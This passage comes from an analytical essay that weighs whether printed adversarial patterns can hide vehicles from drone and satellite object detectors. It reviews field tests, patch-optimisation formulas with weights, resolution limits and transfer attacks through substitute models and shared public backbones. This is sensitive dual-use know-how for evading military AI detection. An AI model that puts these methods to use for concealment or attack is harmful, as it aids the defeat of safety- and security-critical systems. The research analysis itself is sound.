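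*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) adds that a white-box test covers black-box attackers, because anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them and use only the loss. But this holds only for attackers limited to the changes to the image that the test allows. The test doesn't cover a soldier who throws a net over his truck, even if he knows little about the model. Gilmer and colleagues quote earlier security researchers who warned that designers should assume few things stay secret, but also that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make a test too pessimistic.

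Excessive pessimism can lead researchers to reject defences that would be useful in practice. Eykholt and colleagues looked at 31 defences in an IBM software library and found that every one either filtered the model's inputs or tried to make the model more robust. They tested a different approach, a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm when two are nearly identical. It caught PGD attackers in 93 of 100 trials against the adversarially trained network. When attackers made 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts, it caught them in 75, and with longer gaps they almost always got through. Reviewers who demand a perfect defence would reject this monitor, though it forces attackers to take longer and risk discovery. It would do little for a drone, which the enemy can't query, but the army could add other partial protections.

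Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023, and they blame these standards for the imbalance. The imbalance appears to depend on the topic, judging by the counts in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026). A 2024 survey on black-box attacks cites 172 papers on attacks and five on defences, while a 2023 survey of mathematically certified defences cites 19 on attacks and 162 on defences.

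Assumptions that favour the attacker can also support the sceptic's case. In many of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker deliver the attack digitally and gave him full knowledge of the model, because this was the best case for him. If an attack fails even under these conditions, it is unlikely to work for a soldier who has to paint it on a real truck, but a success doesn't show that he could reproduce it there.

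## Whether printed patterns work from the air

The sceptic's second premise is that patterns that work on a screen lose their effect when they are printed and filmed from a drone. Printers can't reproduce every colour, sun and shade alter the colours they do reproduce, the enemy chooses the drone's angle and distance, and the camera sharpens and compresses the picture. Researchers have rarely tested this premise from the air, and their results conflict. One team's paper patterns cut a detector's confidence in cars by up to 80% from a height of 40 metres, while another team's patterns stopped affecting the detection of a Jeep above about 30 metres.

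### Designing a pattern for the open air

Designers allow for changes in view when they compute the pattern. They estimate its average effect over all likely views from random samples, because they can't calculate it exactly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a model labelled a rifle.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, applied the method to hiding cars from YOLOv3, a public detector. YOLOv3 gives each box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the box contains any object at all. The researchers looked for the pattern P that solves

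minimise the average of max S(x, t(P)) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Here x is a photograph of cars from above, t is a random transformation of the pattern, and S is the set of objectness scores that the detector returns once the transformed pattern is on the cars. The formula uses the highest score because one high-scoring box is enough to reveal a car. In each round, a program pastes the pattern into a photograph, resizes it, rotates it by up to 20° in either direction, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It then runs the detector and uses the gradient to adjust the pattern.

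The other two terms make the pattern printable. The non-printability score is

NPS(P) = sum over pixels p of the distance from p to the nearest printable colour

Suppose the optimiser wants a pure red, (1, 0, 0) in red, green and blue, and the closest ink is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). That pixel adds √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.24, to the score. Total variation measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

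TV(P) = sum over pixels of √((difference from the pixel below)² + (difference from the pixel to the right)²)

A pixel of brightness 0.5 with neighbours of 0.8 and 0.1 adds √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. The weights δ and γ determine how much each term counts. Du and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and γ to 2.5.

Smoothing a pattern makes it more effective, up to a point. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a purely digital test of different amounts of smoothing, set by γ. With no smoothing, the pattern reduced objectness by 33%. The reduction rose to 81% at γ = 1 but fell to 47% at γ = 40, where the pattern became a nearly uniform colour.

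Printing seems to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Most designers guess which colours a printer can produce. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) instead printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than requested. The researchers then optimised one pattern with the measured colours and another with an idealised set. The pattern with measured colours was less effective against two of four detectors, but more effective against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes.

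Patterns are less effective when they have to work from many views. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated overhead images, the segmentation model failed on all 24. A single pattern for every vehicle and view made it fail on 58%, or 42% when the pattern also had to be printable. The lower figures are the relevant ones because a vehicle can't be repainted for each photograph.

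Even a pattern designed this way can be used in conditions its designer left out. Du and colleagues, for example, did not include motion blur or video compression in their transformations. A 2024 study by Wei, Wang and colleagues, cited by Woo and Lee, found that differences between cameras can strongly affect an attack.

### How many pixels the pattern gets

Image resolution limits how much of a pattern a camera can record. Ground sample distance, g, is the width of ground covered by one pixel, so a pattern s metres wide is s/g pixels wide in the image. At 0.056 metres per pixel, a 2-metre square pattern is about 36 pixels wide. At 0.5 metres per pixel, it is 4 pixels wide, which leaves 16 pixels for the whole design.

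The camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel. Shrestha and colleagues' pattern has 256 dots along each side, so at 0.056 metres per pixel, each camera pixel blends a square of roughly 7 by 7 dots. They blur the pattern by a matching amount during optimisation, which stops the optimiser from relying on detail the camera can't record.

Height matters only because it changes g. For a camera pointing straight down, g is the height divided by the focal length in pixels, which measures how strongly the lens magnifies. The camera in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation has a focal length of 711 pixels, so g is 0.056 metres per pixel at a height of 40 metres and 0.5 metres per pixel at about 355 metres. A lens with twice the focal length would record the same detail from twice the height. A finding that patterns fail above a certain height therefore applies to one camera and one size of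 pattern.

Low resolution removes detail from the truck as well as the pattern. At 0.5 metres per pixel, a 7-metre truck is only 14 pixels long. Low resolution therefore defeats the pattern only if a detector can still recognise a truck in images too coarse to show the pattern properly.

### The desert test

Zhang and colleagues at RAND drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the technical side. The team took a public detector, Faster R-CNN, and trained one version on satellite images, one on pictures from aircraft and one on drone photographs of a Humvee. The attacker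 knew everything about the models and used expectation over transformation to compute the patches.

When the researchers inserted the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet (30 metres), they made the models mark the Jeep as two separate objects instead of one. Higher up, they had no effect because the camera could no longer see the pattern clearly. Even the frames in which the patches worked would not have hidden the Jeep from an analyst, since two misplaced boxes draw attention to a vehicle about as well as a correct one.

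The test is weaker evidence than its conclusions suggest. The researchers illustrate the physical result with sample frames but give no success rate. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that they did not explore the settings systematically. They still call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which is harsher than Zhang and colleagues' account of the same footage.

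The test conditions were also hard on both the models and the patches. Two of the models were not meant for deserts, none had a category for Jeeps, and the one trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep a building. The attacker computed the patches on the models' training images, which showed other places from other heights, and had not optimised the patches for the glare, dust and trees in the desert.

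Zhang and colleagues suggest that a pattern meant for distant sensors might have to be the size of a football field. By the resolution formula, it could be smaller if the imagery is good. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the resolution of the satellite pictures in one of their training sets, a pattern would need to be about 11 metres wide to cover 36 pixels. A pattern as long as a football field, about 110 metres, would be necessary only at about 3 metres per pixel, and a truck would then be only two or three pixels long and would hardly need hiding. But an 11-metre pattern is still too big for a truck, so their conclusion that the method is feasible only for roughly stationary targets holds for satellite images.

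### Cars from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues got better results with a smaller pattern at similar heights. They printed patterns of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on coated paper and laid them on the roofs of three cars. They then filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They also tried placing three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. As in the desert test, the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

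On the street, roof patterns reduced the cars' average objectness scores by 66% to 80%, whether the cars were parked or moving. In the car park, the pattern reduced the blue car's average score by 79%, the grey car's by 49% and the white car's by only 25%. Cars in the car park typically scored above 0.9 without patterns. If the white car did too, its average score with the pattern was still about 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually have found it.

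Du and colleagues computed their patterns on 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park where they tested them. The patterns were therefore already suited to the place, the height and the camera, which is probably a very important difference from the desert test. A soldier could take similar photographs by flying his own drone over his own truck, but he doesn't know the enemy's camera, and a truck that drives 50 kilometres passes through many different scenes.

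The physical test also lacked a control. Anything on a car's roof hides part of the car, so some of the reduction may not come from the optimisation. Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, where they reduced scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The printed patterns clearly did better than that on the street, but in the car park two of the three cars showed a smaller reduction than the digital random patterns achieved. The comparison is rough, because a random pattern might also have done worse once printed, but it leaves only the blue car as good evidence for the optimised pattern at 60 metres.

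Woo and Lee's physical results come from Du and colleagues' field test, not a second one. Woo and Lee's table credits Du and colleagues and matches all eleven of their values, and the total numbers of video frames also match. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee for a large gap between digital and physical results, and Du and colleagues for the finding that the attack works physically. Both citations rest on the same videos of three cars.

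In Woo and Lee's new digital experiments, strips around the car reduced objectness by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof pattern. In the physical data, the roof pattern did better. They explain that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which is harder to control on a street than on a computer. A roof pattern avoids this problem because it moves with the car. The strips would in any case help a truck driver only where he parks.

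The reversal partly depends on the metric, though. Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, which summarises how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct across all confidence thresholds. On the computer, the roof pattern reduced it from 56.22% to 5.98% and the strips reduced it to 7.46%, so the roof pattern was already stronger by this measure. The effect of simulated weather also depends on the metric. Both teams concluded that adding rain, snow and fog to the optimisation does not help, because the patterns then reduced objectness less. But in Woo and Lee's results, adding weather made average precision fall further for all three placements they tried.

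### Planes in satellite images

Larger targets leave room for larger patterns. The Dutch study *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) looked at aircraft on the ground, which are hard to cover quickly with a net. The researchers, one of them from the defence ministry, pasted a pattern onto each plane in pictures from Google Earth and satellites. The pattern's sides were a fifth as long as those of the box around the plane, so it covered 4% of the box. If the box is 35 metres wide, the pattern is 7 metres wide, which is still 14 pixels across at 0.5 metres per pixel.

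The researchers compared each pattern with random noise of the same size. They treated the boxes that YOLOv2, an older version of the detector, drew on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so its average precision on those images was 100% by definition.

| Pattern | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with the optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the plane, a fifth of the box's width | 52.3% | 5.6% |
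| On the plane, a tenth of the box's width | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the plane, a fifth of the box's width | 99.0% | 83.3% |

Random noise accounts for about half of the large pattern's effect but almost none of the small one's. Reporting only the 5.6% figure would greatly overstate what the optimisation contributed.

Adhikari and colleagues did not print their patterns. They expected printed ones to have a similar effect because people had already fooled detectors with printed patterns at ground level. The desert test, published two years later, gives reason to doubt this, although the Jeep was much smaller than a plane.

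They also tried a less colourful pattern, since bright colours are easy for a person or a defensive program to spot, but it worked much less well. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) examined this problem by testing 24 patterns on drone images. Most significantly reduced the detection of cars, vans, trucks and buses, but most were also easier to detect than the vehicles, so the wrong pattern could make a truck easier to find. A model trained to detect such patterns missed two black-and-white ones because they differed too much from those it had learned.

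### Subtracting the effect of an ordinary sticker

Shrestha and colleagues made the control part of their measure. They count how often a model fails to find a vehicle that carries the optimised decal, and subtract how often it fails when the vehicle carries an unoptimised decal of the same size:

net success = failures with the optimised decal − failures with the ordinary decal

The main test used 2,534 images of a box truck and two pickups in a simulated city, taken from heights of 19 to 63 metres. The decals were 2 metres wide. The optimised decals made the four detectors miss between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles, and the ordinary ones between 1.1% and 4.9%. The attack's net success was at most 2.6 percentage points against any detector, and at most 1.9 points against the one whose weights the attacker knew.

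Successful attacks often worked by only a narrow margin. In the examples the researchers show, vehicles that had scored between 0.57 and 0.90 scored between 0.42 and 0.49 under attack, just below the threshold of 0.5. A user who lowered the threshold to 0.4 would detect those vehicles again but get more false alarms.

The decals worked better against segmentation models, with a net success of up to 59.6 points, though the model with that result found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal. This may be partly because the decals mainly suppressed what they covered. On one segmentation model, the decal removed 11.1% of the vehicle's visible pixels underneath it and 1.9% elsewhere. Losing part of the roof can ruin a segmentation model's outline of a truck, but a detector can still draw a box using the rest of the truck.

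The table shows how quickly the effect on the same segmentation model fades with height. The middle column is calculated from the simulated camera's focal length, for the midpoint of each range.

| Height | Width of the 2-metre decal in pixels | Attack success from nearly overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | about 58 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | about 41 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | about 32 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | about 25 | 3.6% |

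Each percentage comes from fewer than 70 images, but the trend is steep. The attack had almost stopped working when the decal was still 25 pixels wide, long before it shrank to a few coloured squares. The drop at around 30 metres resembles the desert test result, although the camera, task and pattern were different.

These decals were weaker than a soldier's would need to be, because Shrestha and colleagues required them to resemble an ordinary cargo marking and optimised them against a detector and a segmentation model at once. A soldier who didn't care what his truck looked like could ignore the first constraint. When the researchers removed all restrictions on the pixels, success against the segmentation model rose from 12.7% to 26.5%. They do not report the same test for detectors, so the 2.6 points may underestimate what a garish pattern could do against them.

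### Toy trucks and the limits of 21 photographs

For their physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. In a photograph, a model at one-fiftieth scale looks as large from 80 centimetres as the real vehicle would from 40 metres. They photographed each model with and without the decal, and 21 of the 24 pairs corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pictures with the decal.

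Zero successes in 21 attempts does not prove that the success rate is zero. The researchers calculated the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

If the attack's true success rate were 13.3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no success in 21 attempts. The simulated rate from nearly overhead was slightly lower, at 12.1%. The test found no sign that the attack works on a printed decal, but it was too small to rule out a success rate as high as in the simulation. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need about a hundred pairs to tell.

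Even the 13.3% limit may be too low, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent. They came from only seven camera positions, and two photographs from the same position are likely to give the same result. With seven independent attempts, the limit would be about 35%. The session's one success came in a photograph the researchers had to leave out because it corresponded to a height below the simulated range. This fits the pattern of attacks working best at close range, but it is only one photograph. The researchers also warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

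### Why the results differ

| Test | Target and view | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A Jeep, filmed from up to 122 m | The Jeep without patches | Printed patches stopped working above about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | Three cars, filmed from 40 and 60 m | The cars without patterns | Printed roof patterns reduced scores by 25–80% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Planes in satellite images | Random noise of the same size | Digital patterns cut average precision to 5.6%, noise to 52.3% |
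| Shrestha and colleagues | Simulated trucks from 19–63 m | An ordinary decal of the same size | At most 2.6 points more misses by detectors |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Model vehicles, at scaled heights | The models without decals | No success in 21 photographs |

Much of the conflict arises because Du and colleagues measure success differently from Shrestha and colleagues. If a pattern lowers a car's detection score from 0.9 to 0.55, Du and colleagues count a 39% reduction, while Shrestha and colleagues count a failed attack because the detector still finds the car. Du and colleagues' physical figures also include the effect that any sheet of paper on the roof would have, which Shrestha and colleagues subtract.

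The metric and the missing control can't explain everything. On the street, Du and colleagues' printed patterns reduced scores by more than twice as much as random patterns had on the computer, and reductions of that size take a score of 0.9 well below 0.5. Height can't explain the results either, since these patterns were smaller than Shrestha and colleagues' decals and worked from 40 metres. The remaining differences are that Du and colleagues fitted their patterns to one place, attacked only one detector and set no limit on how strange the patterns could look. No team has tested these factors separately on a real vehicle.

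This evidence supports the sceptic's premise for patterns that have to work anywhere and for images too coarse to show the pattern. It does not establish the premise for a pattern made for one site and one known detector, such as a pattern for an aircraft on its own airfield. Every study that looked for a gap between results on screen and in the field found one, but it ranged from almost nothing on Du and colleagues' street to nearly total in the desert.

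None of the physical tests resembles an attack by a strike drone. The Hornet acquires its targets at 300 to 500 metres. With the lens from Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, each pixel would cover 42 centimetres at 300 metres, so a 2-metre pattern would be about 5 pixels wide and a 7-metre truck about 17 pixels long. The pattern would reach 36 pixels only at 40 metres, and by then a tracker that doesn't need to recognise trucks may already be steering the drone. A stronger lens would capture both the pattern and the truck in more pixels at any given distance.

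Such a drone also doesn't look straight down. From 20° above the horizon, a roof appears only a third as deep as from overhead, so the driver would also need patterns on the sides and front. In the simulation, the attack's success rate against the segmentation model fell from 28.9% within 10° of the vertical to zero beyond 60°, but Shrestha and colleagues had optimised the decal only for views within 8° of the vertical. A roof pattern would be more likely to work against a surveillance drone that circles overhead with a long lens, though the drone's video also gives the detector many more frames in which to find the truck.

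## Attacks built on a substitute model

Du and colleagues had the weights of the detector they attacked when they computed their roof patterns. A soldier usually has to compute his pattern on a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers to the enemy's model. The sceptic's third premise is that a soldier can't learn enough about the enemy's model for this to work reliably. Experiments on classifiers contradict this premise when the attacker and the target start from the same public network, but support it when the attacker knows nothing about the target. Few experiments have tested it on object detectors.

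### Why a second model makes the same mistake

Suppose the enemy uses the four-pixel linear model described earlier, with weights of 2, −1, 3 and −2. It gives the original image a score of 0.5 and labels an image "vehicle" if the score is above zero. The attacker doesn't know these weights, so he trains his own model and changes each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers that model's score.

| Attacker's substitute | Its weights | Changes to the pixels | Enemy's score afterwards | Enemy's label |
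|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −2, 2, −1 | −, +, −, + | −0.3 | No vehicle |
| B | 1, 2, 2, −1 | −, −, −, + | −0.1 | No vehicle |
| C | 1, −2, 2, 1 | −, +, −, − | 0.1 | Vehicle |

Substitute A's weights all differ from those in the enemy's model, but their signs match. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs, so the attack is as strong as one made with full knowledge of that model. Substitute B has the wrong sign for pixel 2, but that pixel has the smallest weight in the enemy's model and the attack still succeeds. Substitute C has the wrong sign for pixel 4, and the attack fails. A substitute has to react in the same direction as the enemy's model to the changes that matter most, but it doesn't have to be an exact copy.

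The same altered images often fool separately trained networks. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several explanations. Models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible images where the label changes, so an alteration that pushes an image across one model's boundary often pushes it across another's. The images that fool a model also fill large connected regions, which can overlap between models. Models also learn to use some features that people don't perceive, and an attack that exploits such a feature can work on any model that relies on it.

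*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested how these shared features arise. A network represents each feature as a direction in its internal space. When it has more features than dimensions, the directions overlap, and an attacker can use the overlap to activate the wrong feature. The paper proves that if one model's features are a rotated or mirrored copy of another's, the same input changes are the best attack on both. It then compared pairs of models trained from different random seeds. When correlations ran through all the training data, the models arranged their features alike and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate fell to 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated. Similar training data can therefore make two models vulnerable to the same attack, even if nobody copied anything between them.

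Models can also agree on a label while relying on different parts of the object. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) shows an example in which two networks both recognised a snake, but one focused on its belly and the other on its head and tail. An adversarial pattern on a truck's roof might therefore fail against a detector that relies mainly on the truck's outline. Networks with similar designs tend to rely on more similar features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, two sizes of the same design, learned very similar features, which lets attacks transfer between them.

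### RAND's knowledge ladder

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of knowledge. At every level but the highest, the attacker had to train a substitute. If the attacker didn't know the network's design, the researchers assumed he guessed it wrong.

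| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (white-box) | 65 points | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 63 points | 10% |
| Its training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Its design only | 58 points | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 points | 18% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so a blind guess is right 10% of the time. The attacker who knew nothing still achieved 85% of the white-box effect. Zhang and colleagues then blurred the images used to train the attacker's substitute model, to imitate a camera with a different resolution. This weakened the attack by only 2 points.

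These figures fit poorly with one of the report's key findings, that adversarial attacks are difficult partly because of "high knowledge requirements". In a note, the researchers acknowledge that revealing details of the model gave the attacker only minor advantages in this experiment. They still advise the Pentagon to protect its models' weights and training data, because attackers without them have to collect and label their own images. The experiment did not measure how much effort that takes.

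The experiment also made transfer easy. The images were tiny, and the attacker could change every pixel. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 images are so alike that the attacker's substitute ended up very similar to the target. An army's own photographs of enemy vehicles could differ much more from any images its opponent can collect. It is also unclear how wrong the attacker's guess about the target's design was. The main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the substitute 32, but a note describes a simple three-layer network. The researchers warned that results would vary and recommended similar tests on the models the Pentagon uses.

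They also tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. Shuffling the pixels before they reached the model made the attacks much less effective at every level of attacker knowledge, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. The other defence split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve, so that the army could replace a model whose weights the enemy had stolen. Each model was trained on less data, and the black-box attack reduced their accuracy to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it.

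### Starting from the same public network

In RAND's test, the attacker and the target trained separate networks. In practice, developers commonly start from a pretrained backbone, a publicly available network already trained on general images. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) points out that many applications therefore share the same backbone, which an attacker can also download.

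Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied what a developer inherits along with a backbone. The developer copies every layer except the last, adds a new last layer for his own labels and trains the result on his own images. He can freeze the copied layers, which leaves their weights as they were, or retrain some or all of them. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If an altered image produces the same numbers at the last frozen layer as an image of something else, the later layers must give both the same label, whatever the developer trained them on. The attacker therefore tries to

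minimise D(T(x′), T(t)) subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and t is an image of the object the attacker wants the model to detect. T gives the public network's output at the chosen layer, D is the distance between two such outputs, and d measures the visible change to the image, which must stay below the limit P.

Wang and colleagues attacked four classifiers without using their final weights or training data:

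| Task | Layers frozen | Given the label the attacker chose | Given any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked best on the classifiers with the most frozen layers. The tasks also differed in subject, backbone and permitted change, so freezing may not explain all of the difference. The iris classifier was so sensitive to noise that almost any change misled it. But within the face task, where everything else stayed the same, success fell to 1.2% when the attacker aimed at layer 10 or earlier instead of the last frozen layer.

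Attacking the public backbone in the ordinary way rarely fools the classifiers that developers build on it. When Wang and colleagues altered images until the public network gave a wrong label, fewer than 0.3% of those images fooled the developers' classifiers, whose new last layer had different labels and decision boundaries. To work, the attack has to target the features that the backbone passes to that layer.

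Retraining every layer would give a developer some protection, but it requires many labelled images. With 50 photographs of each person instead of 90, the face classifier was 97.69% accurate with 15 frozen layers but only 19.1% with 13. An army with few labelled photographs of a new enemy vehicle would have the same reason to freeze most of the backbone, which would make its model easier to attack.

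Recent experiments confirm this weakness on a larger scale. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones, using four datasets and four ways of retraining, and made about 20,000 comparisons between attacker and target. Their simplest attack uses nothing but the backbone. It tries to

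maximise 1 − cos(B(x′), B(x))

B(x) is the list of numbers the backbone produces for the image x. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the attack pushes the altered image's features as far as possible from the original's. It needs no labels or queries, yet it was more effective than a strong black-box attack that queries the target, and often nearly as effective as a white-box attack. Having the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developer had trained the model.

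Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, had less success with the same method. They attacked classifiers built on frozen backbones to distinguish AI-generated images from photographs. The method fooled the CLIP and Swin classifiers about half the time and the DINOv2 classifier 28% of the time. They then trained a small stand-in for the developer's last layers, using 20,000 images, and attacked the backbone and the stand-in together. Success rose to 100% for CLIP, 99% for Swin and 56% for DINOv2, almost as high as the white-box rates of 100%, 100% and 62%. In this comparison the attacker had trained on the same images as the developer, but Musso and colleagues report that the attack often remained strong when the training data differed.

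The choice of backbone thus affects how vulnerable the finished model is, even to an attacker who knows everything about it. Attackers can also exploit links other than a shared backbone. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on classifiers of the same kind. A shared backbone mattered most for one attack, but shared pretraining and training data mattered more for the other, which used expectation over transformation, as makers of printed patterns do. A soldier who picked the right design but trained it on unsuitable images might therefore do worse than the experiments with shared backbones imply.

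### From classifiers to drones

All of these experiments attacked classifiers, and the attackers could change the whole image. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari showed in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) that one attack on a backbone also disrupts models that caption images, outline objects or estimate distances, but they did not test object detection. A conference talk, *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, claimed effective attacks on unknown object detectors through open-source models, though its abstract gives no success rates.

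There is reason to expect substitute-model attacks to work less well on detectors, because the pattern has to lower the score of every box that would reveal the truck. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) say that a printable patch is generally harder to make against a detector than against a classifier, but they consider a patch computed on an open-source detector the most practical attack on a version retrained for one site. This doesn't mean that attacks on detectors lose more of their effect when transferred to another model. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the decals did badly against unfamiliar detectors and no better against the one whose weights the attacker knew.

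Public detectors such as the YOLO family would help an attacker only if the enemy's weapons use them or something similar, and the evidence that they do is thin. *AutoDetect*, by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, says that the use of pretrained models and open datasets is "currently crossing over into military applications", because developing such technology without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. But the paper is about poisoning, in which an opponent tampers with the training data, and the remark is a general one about how developers work. Breaking Defense's report that Ukraine built its drone software on publicly available models is more specific, but its headline adds that the models were "trained on classified battlefield data".

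Both accounts are plausible. Labelled photographs of military vehicles are scarce, and Liezenga and colleagues had to gather and annotate their own. But a Russian engineer who knows that Ukrainian developers start from public models still doesn't know which model a particular drone carries or how much of it they retrained. His attack might resemble the one on the face classifier if they froze nearly every layer, but it would be closer to the one on the flower classifier if they retrained the whole network on secret footage. The flower classifier attack failed most of the time, even though the attacker could change every pixel.

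Wang and colleagues found a way to identify a classifier's backbone from its scores. For each of seven public networks, they computed an image that would make the network's frozen layers output only zeros. When a classifier received the image that matched its own backbone, its scores for the different labels became almost equal, and this identified the right network for all seven classifiers they tried. The method works only if the developer has retrained just the last layer and the attacker can submit images and read the scores. An attacker can't submit images to a drone in flight or read its scores, but might be able to identify the backbone directly by examining a captured drone.

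An attacker could also compute one pattern against several likely models, as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster patch. There are few good public networks, so the enemy's model may well be one of those chosen or closely related to one. But each added model constrains the pattern further, just as each added angle or distance does.

### A trial against commercial services

An attacker who knows nothing about the target does much worse. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Baidu, Amazon (AWS) and Alibaba (Aliyun) without knowing their designs or training data. They used their own networks as substitutes, generated altered images with 180 combinations of substitute and algorithm, and sent the images to the services. An attack counted as a success if the service no longer gave the correct label with enough confidence.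 They also tested random noise, without using gradients. They randomly raised or lowered every value in the image by 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and tried up to 1,000 versions until one fooled their own network.

| Service | Average success of the computed attacks | Success of the random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |
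| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The averages describe an inexperienced attacker who picks his method at random. The fast gradient sign method's success rate was about 12 percentage points higher than that of three algorithms that search for the smallest change that works. Across all the attacks, the success rate closely tracked the total size of the change (its L2 norm). Some of the results were therefore poor because laboratory attacks usually keep changes small, which a soldier using paint doesn't have to do.

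The results for random noise make it unclear how much the gradient contributes. The noise was at the maximum size everywhere, and changes that large probably confuse a service somewhat even without being tested on a substitute first. The size of the changes may also explain some of the effect of RAND's black-box attack. That experiment can't rule this out, because none of its five attacks used random noise for comparison. Still, the noise test resembles the soldier's method of trying random paint schemes on a detector and keeping the best, although he can change far less of the image by painting a real truck than Mao and colleagues did.

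Earlier attacks on commercial services had been much more successful. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported error rates of 96.19% for a classifier from Amazon and 88.94% for one from Google. Those attackers had sent 800 queries to the target and trained their substitute on its outputs. The two studies attacked different systems, so queries may not account for the whole gap, but a substitute trained on the target's outputs should imitate it much better than one trained without them.

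Mao and colleagues also found no reliable rule for choosing a substitute. No network design was best against all the services. Substitutes pretrained on a large public dataset were more accurate, but attacks built on them made the services lose the correct label slightly less often. Pretraining did help in a second task, telling men from women. Mao and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to find a good substitute by trial and error.

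A defender can make the attacker's choice of substitute harder with adversarial training. According to *RobustBlack*, attacks computed on ordinary networks do not transfer to networks trained this way. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transfer well among adversarially trained networks, even between different designs, and that plain projected gradient descent worked about as well as a method designed for transfer. An attacker who suspects that the enemy has adversarially trained its model should therefore adversarially train his substitute too. If he is wrong, he may still do reasonably well, since *Defense That Attacks* found that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks remain effective against diverse targets.

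Even if the average success rate were good, a soldier could not infer from it whether his own pattern works. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial image will fool an unknown model. This matters less to a spammer, who can send a thousand images and profit from the few that get through. But if a commander paints one pattern on forty trucks and it doesn't transfer to the enemy's model, it will probably fail on all forty.

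## Attacking without queries or feedback, and what captured systems change

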